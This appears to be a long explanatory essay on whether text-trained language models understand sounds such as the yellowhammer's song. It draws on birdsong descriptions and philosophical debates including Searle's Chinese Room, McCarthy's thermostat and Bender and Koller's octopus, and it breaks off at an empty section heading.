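# Whether language models understand the sound of a bird singing or only produce fitting replies about it

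## What it could mean to understand a birdsong from text

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from a very large collection of writing. Some language models also learn from pictures and recordings, but text-trained models learn only from text. A text-trained model can still discuss sounds, although it has never received any as input. If asked about the yellowhammer, a small yellow-headed bunting of European farmland, it can reply that the male sings from the top of a hedge, that the song is a quick run of short notes with a long one at the end, and that British birdwatchers remember it as "a little bit of bread and no cheese".

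Some people think a model that gives such a reply is only mimicking the writing it learned from. The philosopher John Searle argued more generally, in his Chinese Room argument, that running a program is only following formal rules, and that this is not enough for understanding, however good the replies. Others think a model that handles so much writing about sounds must come to represent something of the sounds. They disagree partly because "understand" covers several abilities, and a model could have some of them without the others. Distinguishing these abilities requires a rough idea of how the model works and what people have written about birdsong.

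### How a text-trained model works

The program first cuts text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The model then "reads tokens and predicts the next one" (Xie and Alanwar, 2026, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*). Given "a little bit of bread and no", it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During training, an automatic procedure compares those probabilities with the token that really came next and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more probable. Training thus lowers the sum of −log p(next token | tokens before it) over the whole collection of text. Developers usually train the model further on examples of good answers, which are also text. To write a reply, the model picks a token, adds it to the end and repeats the process.

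To get from tokens to probabilities, the model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector with information from the tokens before it. "Cheese" starts out as the same vector in a recipe and in a bird guide, but after a few layers the two vectors differ because the words before them differ. A representation is a pattern of numbers like this that stands for an input and that the model's later steps use.

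The closeness of two vectors is commonly measured by the cosine of the angle between them, cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Words that appear in similar surroundings tend to have vectors that are close together, so closeness is informative, but it is easy to misread. The pine bunting's song is almost identical to the yellowhammer's, but a model that places the two songs close together has not necessarily registered how they sound. The birds are also near relatives that interbreed, which is reason enough for people to write about them together.

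### What people have written about the yellowhammer

Tim, a contributor to the website markavery.info, traces the bread-and-cheese phrase to Beatrix Potter in 1911 and credits Enid Blyton with making it popular. The phrase matches the song's rhythm. The Scottish Wildlife Trust, in *Little bit of bread and no cheese* (2012), describes the song as a quick string of five to eight notes followed by a much longer one, and the phrase has eight short syllables before "cheese".

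The phrase fits the song when somebody says it. The spelling doesn't show that "cheese" is held longer than "bread", but a human reader pronounces the phrase, aloud or silently, and stretches the last word. A text-trained model receives the tokens and doesn't pronounce them, so it depends on sentences like the Trust's, in which a person has described the rhythm.

Imitative spellings show more of the song's pattern. The RSPB, a British bird charity, gives the mnemonic but adds that the song sounds more like "si-si-si-si-si bzuuuu". A page on a Czech Academy of Sciences website has "tsi-tsi-tsi-tsi-tsi-dzee", which it calls clumsy. Both spellings show the repetition and the change of consonant, and the RSPB's also shows the long ending. Ordinary words may carry traces of sound too. *Cracking arbitrariness* (2025) reports that spoken English words connected with hearing resemble the sounds they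 refer to more than chance would predict, even when words that people perceive as onomatopoeic are excluded. But this resemblance is in how the words sound, and spelling preserves only some of it. It is also hard to tell what an imitation keeps of the original sound because, as Assaneo, Nichols and Trevisan point out in *The Anatomy of Onomatopoeia* (2011), people turn even simple noises into complicated strings of vowels and consonants.

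FSS Birding, a birdwatcher's website, also gives measurements for one Ayrshire male that alternated between two versions of the song. In the faster, higher version, 10 or 11 syllables between 4.22 and 6.76 kilohertz (thousands of vibrations per second) take 1.07 seconds. A single "cheese" follows at about 4.85 kilohertz and lasts 0.68 seconds, six or seven times as long as one of the short syllables. The slower version has about 12 syllables between 3.07 and 5.04 kilohertz and a "cheese" at 4.4 kilohertz. For comparison, the top note of a piano is near 4 kilohertz.

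Xie and Alanwar compare a word to an index into a table that speakers share. On their account, writing contains the indices and the relations among them, while the senses supply the contents of the entries. The kilohertz figures are hard to reconcile with a strict reading of this, because they describe the sound itself, and someone with a tone generator could use them to produce a crude imitation of a yellowhammer's song. Still, they describe one bird on a hobbyist's page, and a reader who had never heard anything would not learn from "4.85 kilohertz" what such a note is like.

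Listeners also write about how the song strikes them. Magzter's *Hammer Time*, a magazine article whose writer always enjoys hearing it, describes the last note as "wheezy". A text-trained model can draw on plenty of sentences like this and produce more.

### What words leave out

A rough calculation shows how much information the mnemonic leaves out. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate that an ear receives 705,600 bits per second from CD-quality sound. At that rate, the Ayrshire bird's fast song, which lasts 1.84 seconds, comes to about 1.3 million bits. The mnemonic has 35 characters, or 280 bits at eight bits each. This comparison exaggerates the loss, because much of the data on a CD makes no difference to a listener. But even at 4,750 bits per second, the lowest rate they give for intelligible telephone speech, the song would need about 8,700 bits, roughly thirty times as many as the mnemonic.

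Much of what goes missing is variety. The Czech page reports about 48 ways of singing the opening, recorded in one study area in 2016. They sound alike to people but look plainly different on a sonogram, a plot of frequency against time. In the song that the page illustrates, the bird alternates two elements 18 times before the ending, far more than five to eight notes. *What Can the "Little Bit of Bread" in Yellowhammer Song Tell Us?*, by the ornithologists Petrusek and Petrusková, describes recordings of 237 males in which almost every new recording contained an uncatalogued opening phrase. The endings vary by region, and many sound more like "a little bit of bread and cheese, please". According to the Czech page, the bird omits the ending about half the time. A model trained on text has all these accounts but no recording to show which of them fits which bird.

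Other details are missing from written descriptions because people do not hear them. The Ayrshire recording contains an element 0.04 seconds long, as high as 8 kilohertz, which shows on the sonogram but is difficult to pick out by ear. Scientific American's *What Birds Really Listen for in Birdsong (It's Not What You Think)* recounts a 2002 experiment on fine structure, the changes within a sound from one millisecond to the next. Zebra finches, canaries and budgerigars detected differences two to three times smaller than those people could detect. Field guides also emphasize patterns that may mean little to the bird. They often mention that the indigo bunting sings its notes in pairs, but when the biologist Stephen Emlen played wild buntings a version with the pairs broken up, they defended their territories just as fiercely. Writing about birdsong therefore describes what humans hear, so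 the fair standard for a text-trained model is a human listener's grasp of the song, not everything in the recording.

Human listeners do not always agree on what a birdsong sounds like. In *Why Bird Song Can Not Be Described Adequately* (1937), Albert Brand reported that the alder flycatcher reminded him of the phoebe, while his colleague Arthur Allen thought it resembled the olive-sided flycatcher, a likeness Brand could not hear at all. Brand attributed this to differences in hearing. Many of the roughly sixty people tested at Cornell University heard certain frequencies poorly, some as low as 4,000 vibrations per second, which is within the range of much birdsong. He concluded that no description could be adequate and that catch phrases were only aids to identification.

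His evidence was mostly anecdotal, and a later experiment was more encouraging. In *Describing the sounds of nature*, Vella, Johnson and colleagues (2021) played the calls of ten Australian birds to 104 people, who rated how well each of twelve words, such as "trill", "hoot" and "buzz", described each call. For five of the calls, one word was rated clearly above the rest. For the others, several words were rated highly. People agreed most about which words did *not* fit. Ordinary sound words therefore narrow down what a call sounds like without specifying it exactly, and much of the information they give is about what the call doesn't sound like. Field guides have little that is more exact. A standard notation, in which two people would write the same call the same way, was still only a suggestion when Earbirding's *The Vowels of Birds* discussed it.

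Audubon, the American bird conservation organisation, explains that a birdsong mnemonic has to help a person recognise the song on hearing it. The mnemonic does not have to be exact, because the listener hears the song itself and uses the phrase as a label. A model trained on text has the label and many remarks about it, but not the sound.

### Five senses of "understand the sound"

With this in view, the question whether a model understands the yellowhammer's song splits into five.

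| Sense | What it would mean for the yellowhammer | Kind of test that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Giving fitting replies | The model discusses the song as an informed person would | Questions put to the model |
| Knowing facts about the sound | It gets the pitch, rhythm and length right, also when the question takes an unfamiliar form | Questions with checkable answers, especially answers that nobody is likely to have written down |
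| Having a matching structure | Its representations of similar sounds lie close together, and those of different sounds far apart | Comparisons with human judgments or recordings; searches inside the network |
| Recognising the sound | It can tell a recording of a yellowhammer from one of another bird | Experiments that connect the model to audio |
| Having the experience | There is something it is like for the model to hear the song | None of the tests described here |

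Fitting replies are the weakest evidence of understanding, because memory alone can produce them. To finish "a little bit of bread and no" with "cheese", a program needs only a stored copy of the phrase. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out that a program could predict every position in a game of noughts and crosses from a lookup table, and that it would be odd to say it has a model of the game. They therefore look at the inside of a network instead of its answers. By their definition, a network contains a model of some part of the world if a *simple* function, such as a linear one, turns its internal numbers into a simplified description of that part. Researchers search for such a function by training a probe, a small model meant to extract one kind of information from a larger model's representations. For birdsong,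 that information might be the pitch.

The probe has to be simple because a complicated enough one could work out the relations itself. Li and colleagues also ask that an equally simple function should not succeed on the network's input. Counts of which words occur near which already contain a rough map of some relations, such as the one between countries and their capitals, before a network processes them. If the likeness between two birds' songs could also be read directly from word counts, the network would have contributed little to the result. The finding would still support the view that text can convey how sounds relate to each other, which is a separate question.

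A model could represent the distances between sounds perfectly and still be unable to match a recording to its place among them. This is the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols connect to anything besides other symbols. A text-trained model also cannot take in recordings, so researchers have to attach an audio encoder, a network that turns recorded sound into a representation, and then work out how much of any success is due to the encoder. Recognition can exist without the other abilities, too. A phone app that names birds from their songs, for example, may be unable to answer questions about them.

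Understanding a birdsong could also mean knowing what it is like to hear it. A person deaf from birth could know every fact in the field guides, and could learn from others which songs resemble each other, without ever having heard one. Asking a model doesn't help show whether it has this experience. If it writes that it loves the drawn-out "cheese" in the yellowhammer's song, listeners have written the same, so we would expect the sentence from its training whether or not it experiences anything.

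### Why the tests need text-trained models

Many of the leading models of 2026 take images or audio as well as text. Xie and Alanwar note that most of these systems convert pictures and sound into tokens and feed them to the same language component. When one of these models describes a yellowhammer well, the description may draw partly on recordings, pictures of sonograms or text, and a reader cannot tell which from the answer. A model that has access to audio may also not use it. Audio-language models join a language model to an audio encoder, but Xie and Alanwar cite some that answered questions about a speaker's voice from the transcript of the words.

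An experiment on what text alone can teach therefore needs a model whose developers have documented that it was trained only on text. A chat window that accepts only typing is not enough evidence, because the model behind it may also have been trained on other data, such as audio. Models with such documentation are often older or smaller than the best current systems, so a failure may reflect the weakness of the model rather than the limits of learning from text. A success is easier to interpret, provided the test has ruled out memorised answers.

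## The Chinese Room and the thermostat

Philosophers argued about machines that give fitting replies long before language models existed. Two examples from around 1980 still shape the argument, and people now compare language models to both. One is a man who answers questions in Chinese without knowing a word of the language. The other is a household thermostat, to which the computer scientist John McCarthy ascribed beliefs.

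### The man in the room

Searle (1980) wrote *Minds, Brains, and Programs* in response to programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. A program of this kind could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, even though this isn't in the story, because its programmers had given it general information about restaurants. Some people in the field took this to mean that the program literally understood the story. Their view, which Searle called strong AI, was that a computer with the right program has a mind and is more than a useful tool for studying minds.

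To test this view, he imagined doing the computer's job himself. He sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing, which means nothing to him. People outside pass in a second batch and then a third, along with rules in English for matching the shapes in one batch to the shapes in another and for choosing which shapes to hand back. He doesn't know that the people outside call the second batch a story, the third batch questions, and the shapes he hands back answers. If the rules are good enough, nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories just as well, but he does that by understanding them, and he understands none of the Chinese.

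*The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reduces this to three steps:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so most of the dispute is about the second step, especially whether the man is the thing whose understanding matters. Searle also concluded more broadly that no amount of handling symbols by their shapes (syntax), which is what a program does, produces meaning (semantics). He accepted that machines can think, since he considered brains to be machines that think. But he held that brains think through their biology, and that running a program is not enough.

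Suppose the man grew up hearing nightingales sing every spring. Someone passes in a question about which bird is famous for singing at night. He follows the rules and hands back 夜莺, the Chinese for "nightingale". He has given the correct name of a bird whose song he knows well, but he has no idea that the name and the song are connected. So a person can know a bird's song and produce its name without understanding the name.

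If hearing matters to understanding, the man in the room is better placed than a text-trained model. Someone could teach him by pointing at a singing nightingale and then at the two characters. The same lesson wouldn't help the model, because it can't take in the song and has no memory of one.

### Systems, brains and other minds

The most common reply to Searle is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and do all the work in his head. The entire system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

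Critics think this answer is too hasty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jack Copeland objected that something inside the man might understand Chinese even if the man does not. Parts of our brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, even though most of us couldn't write those equations down. McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, compared the case to Jekyll and Hyde. Dr Jekyll, the process that Mr Hyde carries out in his head, might understand Chinese even though Hyde, the man, does not.

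David Cole made a similar point with personal questions, such as what the room had for breakfast. Suppose someone asks the room in Chinese whether it has ever heard a nightingale, and the rules produce a fond answer about a garden in Hangzhou. The man has never been to Hangzhou, and his memories of the wood didn't affect the answer. So if anyone understands the conversation, it isn't him, and his failure to understand it doesn't settle whether someone else does.

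Searle had a further answer to the systems reply, and it matters more for birdsong. The part of the man that handles English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese has only rules about which squiggle follows which. Crediting the Chinese part with understanding because its answers are good assumes what is in dispute. Searle added that a stomach can also be described as processing information, and nobody thinks it understands anything. A defender could say that stomachs don't hold conversations, but this leaves open whether the room's words refer to anything. There was no garden in Hangzhou, and only the man in the room has ever been near a nightingale, but his memories play no part in the replies.

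Other critics proposed a program that reproduces the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain while she answers the questions. Searle responded by imagining the same pattern in water pipes, with a valve for each connection between neurons and a man who opens and closes the valves according to the rules. The pipes produce the right answers, but he thought it obvious that neither the man nor the plumbing understands them. He argued that a simulation copies the pattern of the brain's activity but not its causal powers, just as a simulated rainstorm does not make anyone wet.

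Our intuitions about plumbing may be unreliable here. Paul and Patricia Churchland imagined someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't be electromagnetic. The conclusion is wrong because nobody can wave a magnet fast enough to produce visible light. A system of pipes as complicated as a brain is also far outside our experience. Language models are only loosely modelled on brains, so this reply doesn't directly apply to them. But in 1991 Andy Clark accepted Searle's verdict on Schank's programs and rejected it for neural networks, whose internal structures he considered more flexible than explicit rules.

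Searle also considered the objection that we know other people understand only from their behaviour, so a computer that behaves as well deserves the same credit. He replied that the question was what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know they do. Elsewhere in the paper he says we readily attribute mental states to dogs and apes because their behaviour makes no sense otherwise and because they are made of similar stuff to us. Both reasons apply to a neighbour who stops to listen to a nightingale. A text-trained model has no ears, and its remarks about nightingales can be explained by the similar ones people have written. Critics answer that requiring likeness to ourselves may be a prejudice. We would probably not deny that visitors from another planet understood us just because their bodies were strange.

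### Adding a microphone

The robot reply is that the room does lack something, but a computer could gain it if it were put in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, and could interact with the things it talks about. For birdsong, the robot would also need a microphone.

Searle answered the robot reply by arguing that if a computer needs causal relations with the world to understand, then handling symbols is not sufficient, and strong AI is already false. He also denied that adding a camera and motorized legs would help. In his example, the man from the Chinese Room sits inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this, so he processes more symbols without understanding any more than before.

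The appeal of this is clear if the camera is replaced with a microphone. At CD quality, a microphone with a converter produces 44,100 numbers a second, so the 1.84-second song of the Ayrshire yellowhammer becomes about 81,000 numbers. A man could read all of them from a paper tape and not recognise the song, even if he had known it since childhood.

Jerry Fodor, who helped develop the view of the mind as a computer, agreed in 1980 that running a program isn't enough. But he thought Searle had shown only that one kind of causal connection fails, the kind that runs through a man copying symbols, and not that every kind does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* connects this reply with the causal theory of meaning, according to which a symbol gets its meaning from the agent's causal relations to the things the symbol stands for. Hilary Putnam argued along these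 lines in 1981 that a brain kept in a vat since birth, with a computer feeding it a false world, couldn't even refer to brains or vats.

The ear raises a difficulty for Searle as well. It converts changes in air pressure into nerve impulses, which are all that the rest of the brain receives. No single neuron recognises a nightingale in them. If numbers from a microphone are "only more symbols", Searle needs to explain why impulses from an ear are more than that. He answers that brains have causal powers that produce meaning, much as mammary glands have the power to produce milk. He doesn't identify those powers, and he calls it an empirical question whether other materials could have them. His critics' account is also incomplete, since Fodor admitted that nobody knew which causal connections were the right ones.

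Some replies to Searle suggested where to look for understanding. Tim Crane thought that a man who had memorised the rules and then began to act among Chinese people would soon work out what the symbols meant. Margaret Boden pointed out that a program makes a machine do things, and thought that this gave the program some connection to meaning. A robot that produced the word "nightingale" when one sang, turned towards the right tree and stopped repeating a mistake after someone corrected it would have a much richer connection to the bird than a man with a paper tape. Fodor later claimed instead that, with a man intervening between the symbols, the room isn't running the program at all. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate criticism he had received.

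Searle is right that the man wouldn't recognise the song, but this is weak evidence about the robot, for the same reason that the man's ignorance of Chinese is weak evidence about the whole room. Searle's point about strong AI is harder to answer, and Crane conceded it. So Searle and most supporters of the robot reply agree that a computer that handles only text doesn't know what "nightingale" refers to, but they disagree about whether adding the microphone would change that.

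A text-trained model still has an indirect connection to birds. When a person hears a nightingale and writes a sentence about it, training on that sentence slightly changes the model's parameters. People routinely refer to birds they have never encountered by relying on others who have. Whether a model can do the same is disputed, partly because those people have at least heard other sounds.

### A thermostat with three beliefs

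A thermostat has the direct contact that the Chinese Room lacks. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) describes one that turns the heating off when the room is a degree above the setting, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribes three possible beliefs to it ("The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK") and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no other beliefs to it, such as beliefs about the weather or history.

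McCarthy admitted that this was partly a provocation, but he also had a method for attributing beliefs. He wrote B(s, p) for the claim that a machine in state s believes the sentence p, and asked what makes one choice of B better than another. A good B gives the machine beliefs that are reasonably consistent and that change sensibly as new information comes in. It also explains the machine's behaviour as an attempt to reach its goals. If two choices explain the behaviour equally well, the one with fewer beliefs is better, which is why the method attributes no beliefs to stones. The person describing the machine supplies the sentences, and McCarthy said explicitly that we need not suppose the thermostat understands the concept "too cold".

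McCarthy conceded that talk of beliefs tells us little about a simple thermostat, since we can already see how it works. But it can help with a larger system, such as the heating in his house. When it was too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold. In fact, the downstairs controller had "tried" to stop the hot water and "couldn't", because a valve had stuck.

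Searle quoted McCarthy's claim to argue that strong AI has absurd consequences. If strong AI implies that "the hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs in the same sense that our spouses and children do, something is wrong with it. A science of the mind has to explain how people differ from thermostats and livers, and a theory under which everything has a mind can't do that. Searle asked readers to think for one minute about what it would take for the thermostat to have real beliefs, ones that could be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. He later told the story for laughs. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reproduces a passage in which he recalls asking McCarthy what his thermostat believed and hearing the same three sentences in reply.

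Searle's reductio will persuade only people who already agree that thermostats have no beliefs, since he openly says he is asserting this without argument. He also applies McCarthy's claim to telephones and light switches, although McCarthy had written about machines "capable of problem solving". McCarthy objected to this in his 1980 comments, saying that ascribing beliefs makes sense only where it is the best way to express what somebody knows about a system. If you tell a child that a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, the child can predict what will happen. He compared simple cases like this to 0 and 1, which we include among the numbers although nobody needs a number system to count a single object. In a 1983 draft, McCarthy cited similar language from a manufacturer's instructions for an electric blanket, which warned that its control would "think"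 the whole room was cold if placed on a draughty window sill.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended this way of talking more generally. We take what he called the intentional stance towards something when we assume that it acts rationally, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict its behaviour from that. For Dennett, having beliefs consists in being a system whose behaviour this method reliably predicts. In his essay *True Believers* (1981), he noted that very little ties a thermostat's states to temperature in particular. The same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to other equipment. If engineers gave it more ways of sensing the room and acting on it, its internal states would fit fewer and fewer alternatives. He thought there was no exact point at which such a device would begin to represent the world.

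The same is true of sound. A lamp that switched on whenever a note near 4.85 kilohertz lasted for about two-thirds of a second would respond to the last note of the Ayrshire yellowhammer, but also to anyone who whistled at that pitch for that long. Nothing inside the lamp distinguishes birds from whistles, so we have little reason to say its state is about yellowhammers. We would have more reason to say so of a device that also tracked the preceding run of short notes, the season and the direction of the sound.

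Fred Dretske wanted an account of belief that did more than yield useful predictions. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he begins with indicators, which are states that reliably accompany some condition. The metal strip in a thermostat indicates temperature because it bends as the temperature changes. But an indicator can be wrong only if it has the *function* of indicating something. The strip's function is to indicate the temperature of the room, so it misrepresents the room when someone holds a candle under it. It has this function only because its designers gave it one. Dretske argued that in an animal that learns, an internal indicator can come to control behaviour because of what it indicates, and then its function doesn't depend on anyone else's purposes. He thought beliefs arise in this way.

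Trained networks are hard to place in this scheme. When engineers train a bird-call classifier, a program that assigns species names to recordings, the training strengthens certain internal states because they correlate with yellowhammer songs. This resembles the learning that Dretske had in mind, although people supplied the labels. Training a model on text strengthens whatever helps to predict the next token, so on Dretske's account the model's states would primarily represent patterns of text. They could represent sounds too, but only if something about the sounds helped with the prediction.

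None of this concerns experience, which David Chalmers discusses in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), where he considers whether there is something it is like to be a thermostat. Experience seems to become simpler as we go from people to mice to slugs, and it is hard to say where it would stop. If experience goes with information processing, a device with three states might have an extremely simple experience. In his *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, he describes a damaged creature that has lost every sensation except hot and cold. It would still experience something, and a thermostat looks like a reasonable model of it. Chalmers was exploring a possibility and had no evidence that thermostats feel anything. Even if the yellowhammer lamp did have some simple experience, that would not give it any knowledge of birds.

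### Where the comparisons fail

The room and the thermostat fail as models of understanding in opposite ways. The room can produce replies about nightingales for hours without any direct connection to a nightingale. The thermostat responds to the temperature itself, but it has no concept of temperature and can't relate it to anything else. Most of the systems people argue about fall somewhere between the two.

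| | Replies about birdsong | Causal contact with the sound | Internal structure | Experience of the sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searle's room | Fluent, by assumption | Only through the people who wrote the rules | *Disputed:* rules for matching shapes, or a system that understands | *Disputed:* the man has heard birds, but critics ask about the whole system |
| Thermostat | None | None; it responds to temperature | *Disputed:* three states, which McCarthy counts as beliefs | None of sound; *disputed* whether it experiences anything |
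| Text-trained model | Fluent, with errors | *Disputed:* only through human writers | *Disputed:* learned vectors, which may or may not reflect how sounds relate | *Disputed*, with no direct input from sound |
| Bird-call classifier | A species name | Direct, through recordings | Learned patterns that separate one song from another | *Disputed*, though few people claim it |
| Audio-language model | Fluent, with errors | *Disputed:* direct, or only more symbols | Representations of text joined to representations of recordings | *Disputed* |
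| Human listener | Varies with knowledge | Direct, through the ears | Concepts connected to remembered sounds | Yes |

The table also shows why a single comparison can mislead. Calling a text-trained model a thermostat overstates its contact with the world and greatly understates its internal structure. Calling an audio-language model a Chinese Room assumes, with Searle, that connecting a program to a robot's sensors would not give it understanding.

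### The giant spreadsheet

What a language model has learned takes the form of very large tables of numbers, so people who dismiss these models as giant spreadsheets are partly right. But the comparison usually also implies that the model looks up a reply somebody has already stored.

No table could hold a reply to every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible prompts of just 20 tokens, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Most of those prompts are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each step, there would be 10²⁰ prompts, far more than the 10¹² learned numbers in a trillion-parameter model. The model therefore has to calculate its replies from something more compact than a list. For example, it probably has no stored answer to whether a yellowhammer sounds more like a sewing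 machine followed by a squeaky gate or like a dripping tap.

This rebuttal has limits, because models do memorise common phrases, probably including the yellowhammer's mnemonic. It also weakens Searle's argument less than people sometimes suppose, because that argument never depended on a lookup table. Searle claimed that a person could follow any program's formal principles without understanding, and a person with a pencil could in principle multiply a model's numbers together. For a model with seven billion of these numbers, each token takes about 14 billion additions and multiplications. At one a second, a single token would take the person some 440 years. The Churchlands' magnet example is a reason for caution here, since we have very little idea what to expect from a process on that scale, and imagining a man with a rulebook doesn't tell us much.

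### Wright's case for understanding

The journalist Robert Wright argues that language models have defeated Searle's argument. In Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, he sets aside the question of experience, since nobody knows how to settle it, and defines understanding as processing information with structures that work like those the human brain uses when it understands. He describes how a model places words in a "semantic space". In his simplified version, each animal has one number for how deadly it is and one for how fast, so a rattlesnake might be at (8, 3) and a tiger at (10, 10). Real models use thousands of dimensions, and words with similar meanings end up close together. Wright concludes that models have the semantics that Searle said computers lack.

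He contrasts this with the room, where the man's rules convert one string of symbols into another with no map of meaning in between. A model at the start of training is as ignorant as the man, but it has no rulebook, so training has to build such a map. But Searle's rulebook could contain the model's own numbers. The map would then be on paper in the room, and the man would use it without knowing what it was. Searle would say that nobody in the room understands the map, and Wright would have to answer that the system as a whole does. Wright's argument improves on earlier versions of the systems reply by describing the structure they left vague.

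Wright's simplified example is also easier to interpret than a real model, because he labels his axes "lethality" and "speed", while a model's dimensions come without labels. Two birds being represented close together doesn't by itself show that the model has registered how they sound. Wright's essay gives good reasons to look inside models for pitch or rhythm, but no evidence about sound.

Wright anticipates the objection that a map of how words relate to each other doesn't connect them to things in the world. Asked whether the map alone would count as being *about* apples, he answers "Beats me!" and turns to models that accept images. If someone points a phone at an apple, such a model can name it, say that it is a fruit and suggest a dessert. This is a version of the robot reply, so Searle's answer to that reply applies, as do the objections to his answer. The example doesn't help the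 case for a text-trained model, which has no camera or microphone. Wright is also mistaken in saying that Searle's 1980 paper never mentions consciousness. The paper uses the word, but its argument doesn't rest on consciousness, which Searle made central only in later summaries.

### Harnad on detecting and feeling

Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist who edited the journal that published Searle's paper, has defended the argument against the systems reply since 1989. He thinks words get their meaning through the senses and action, and that even a robot that can sense and act could lack feeling. He also publishes his conversations with chatbots, and readers can easily mistake the generated text for his own views.

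In *Doing and Feeling*, a conversation with a chatbot, Harnad says that machines which detect and respond to their own internal states are everywhere, from burglar alarms to language models. He finds it remarkable how articulately language models use words in doing this. For him, a conscious state is one that it feels like something to be in, and detection without feeling is an ordinary physical process. The chatbot says in the same exchange that the thermostat analogy "already covers it." Harnad's distinction means that an audio-language model could correctly report a birdsong's long, wheezy last note without hearing it as a person does. But the distinction doesn't tell us which machines feel nothing. Harnad assumes that a burglar alarm doesn't feel, while Chalmers asked whether we are entitled to assume that about even the simplest devices.

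In a later conversation, *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs*, Harnad says he is as sure that models don't feel as he is that people and most animals do. He says his confidence comes from empathy rather than an argument. The conversation began with a June 2026 essay in which the writer Ted Chiang argued that AI isn't conscious.

The chatbot Claude's response contains a serious objection. Harnad holds that our instincts about other minds evolved when only humans could hold a conversation, so they don't protect us from being fooled by a machine. If so, those instincts may be unreliable both when people sense a mind in a chatbot and when Harnad senses none. Harnad replied that language models "cheat" by drawing on the "Big Gulp", his name for an enormous quantity of writing by people whose words were connected to the world. That is a good reason not to treat the models' fluency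 as a sign of feeling, but it isn't evidence that they lack feeling.

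## Whether words alone can convey what a sound is like

Harnad's complaint about the "Big Gulp" goes back to his 1990 paper *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, in which he imagines someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language with only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains unfamiliar characters with more unfamiliar characters, so the learner can never find out what any of them stands for. Scholars have deciphered unknown scripts by drawing on languages they already knew, but this learner doesn't know any.

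Harnad thought the senses solve this problem. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), he held that perception lets us tell things apart and sort them into kinds. We store sensory copies of what we perceive, reduce them to the features that separate one kind from another, and name the kinds. These names form a basic vocabulary that we can combine to learn other words. Someone who learned "horse" and "stripes" by looking at horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a description.

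If Harnad is right, descriptions can convey a new sound only to someone who has already heard others. This would explain why field guides work for people who can hear. A guide that compares the grasshopper warbler's song to an angler's reel running out lets the reader imagine the song from a sound she knows, and she may recognise the bird the first time she hears it. A text-trained model has the same comparison, but it has never heard a reel, so the description could not convey the song to it.

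### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU*, the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) applied this reasoning to language models. They use "form" for the marks on a page or the tokens in a file. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers use the expressions to convey, and understanding an expression as finding the right intent. Intents are about things outside language, such as a window someone wants you to open. A text-trained model receives only form, and Bender and Koller argue that no amount of it will reveal the intents.

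"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning, and illustrates this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at spotting patterns, and after a while it can predict how B will answer. One day it cuts the cable and answers A itself. Small talk goes smoothly. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it sends a compliment of the kind B used to send after similar messages. A is satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into it. Finally, a bear chases A, who asks how to turn some sticks into a weapon, and the octopus has no idea how to help.

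The bear is no longer a good test. Bender and Koller put a similar plea to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that newer models often answer such questions plausibly, so they consider an octopus whose replies never reveal that it isn't human. Bender and Koller's claim that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects still holds. Presumably it couldn't pick out a nightjar from three recordings either, however many messages about nightjars it had intercepted.

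It is less certain that the octopus would fail with sounds than with coconuts, because it experiences time as A and B do. Critics have pointed out that it could learn "good morning" from the hour at which the message arrives, and it could learn "minutes" from the silence that follows "back in ten minutes". If A then writes that the nightjar churrs for minutes without a break while the cuckoo repeats two notes, the octopus might match the descriptions to recordings by rhythm alone. A model trained on text lacks this timing information, because its tokens have an order but no duration.

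Bender and Koller also imagine a model trained on Java programs, with no record of what any program does when run. Their argument is strongest in this case. Writing about birds, by contrast, contains many descriptions of how the song sounded, and some of it imitates the song. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that text mirrors the world in less obvious ways. People usually narrate events in the order they happened, as in "Veni, vidi, vici", and put words for connected things close together. Text therefore carries some information about what people use it to talk about, and the dispute is over how much.

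### Mary without hearing

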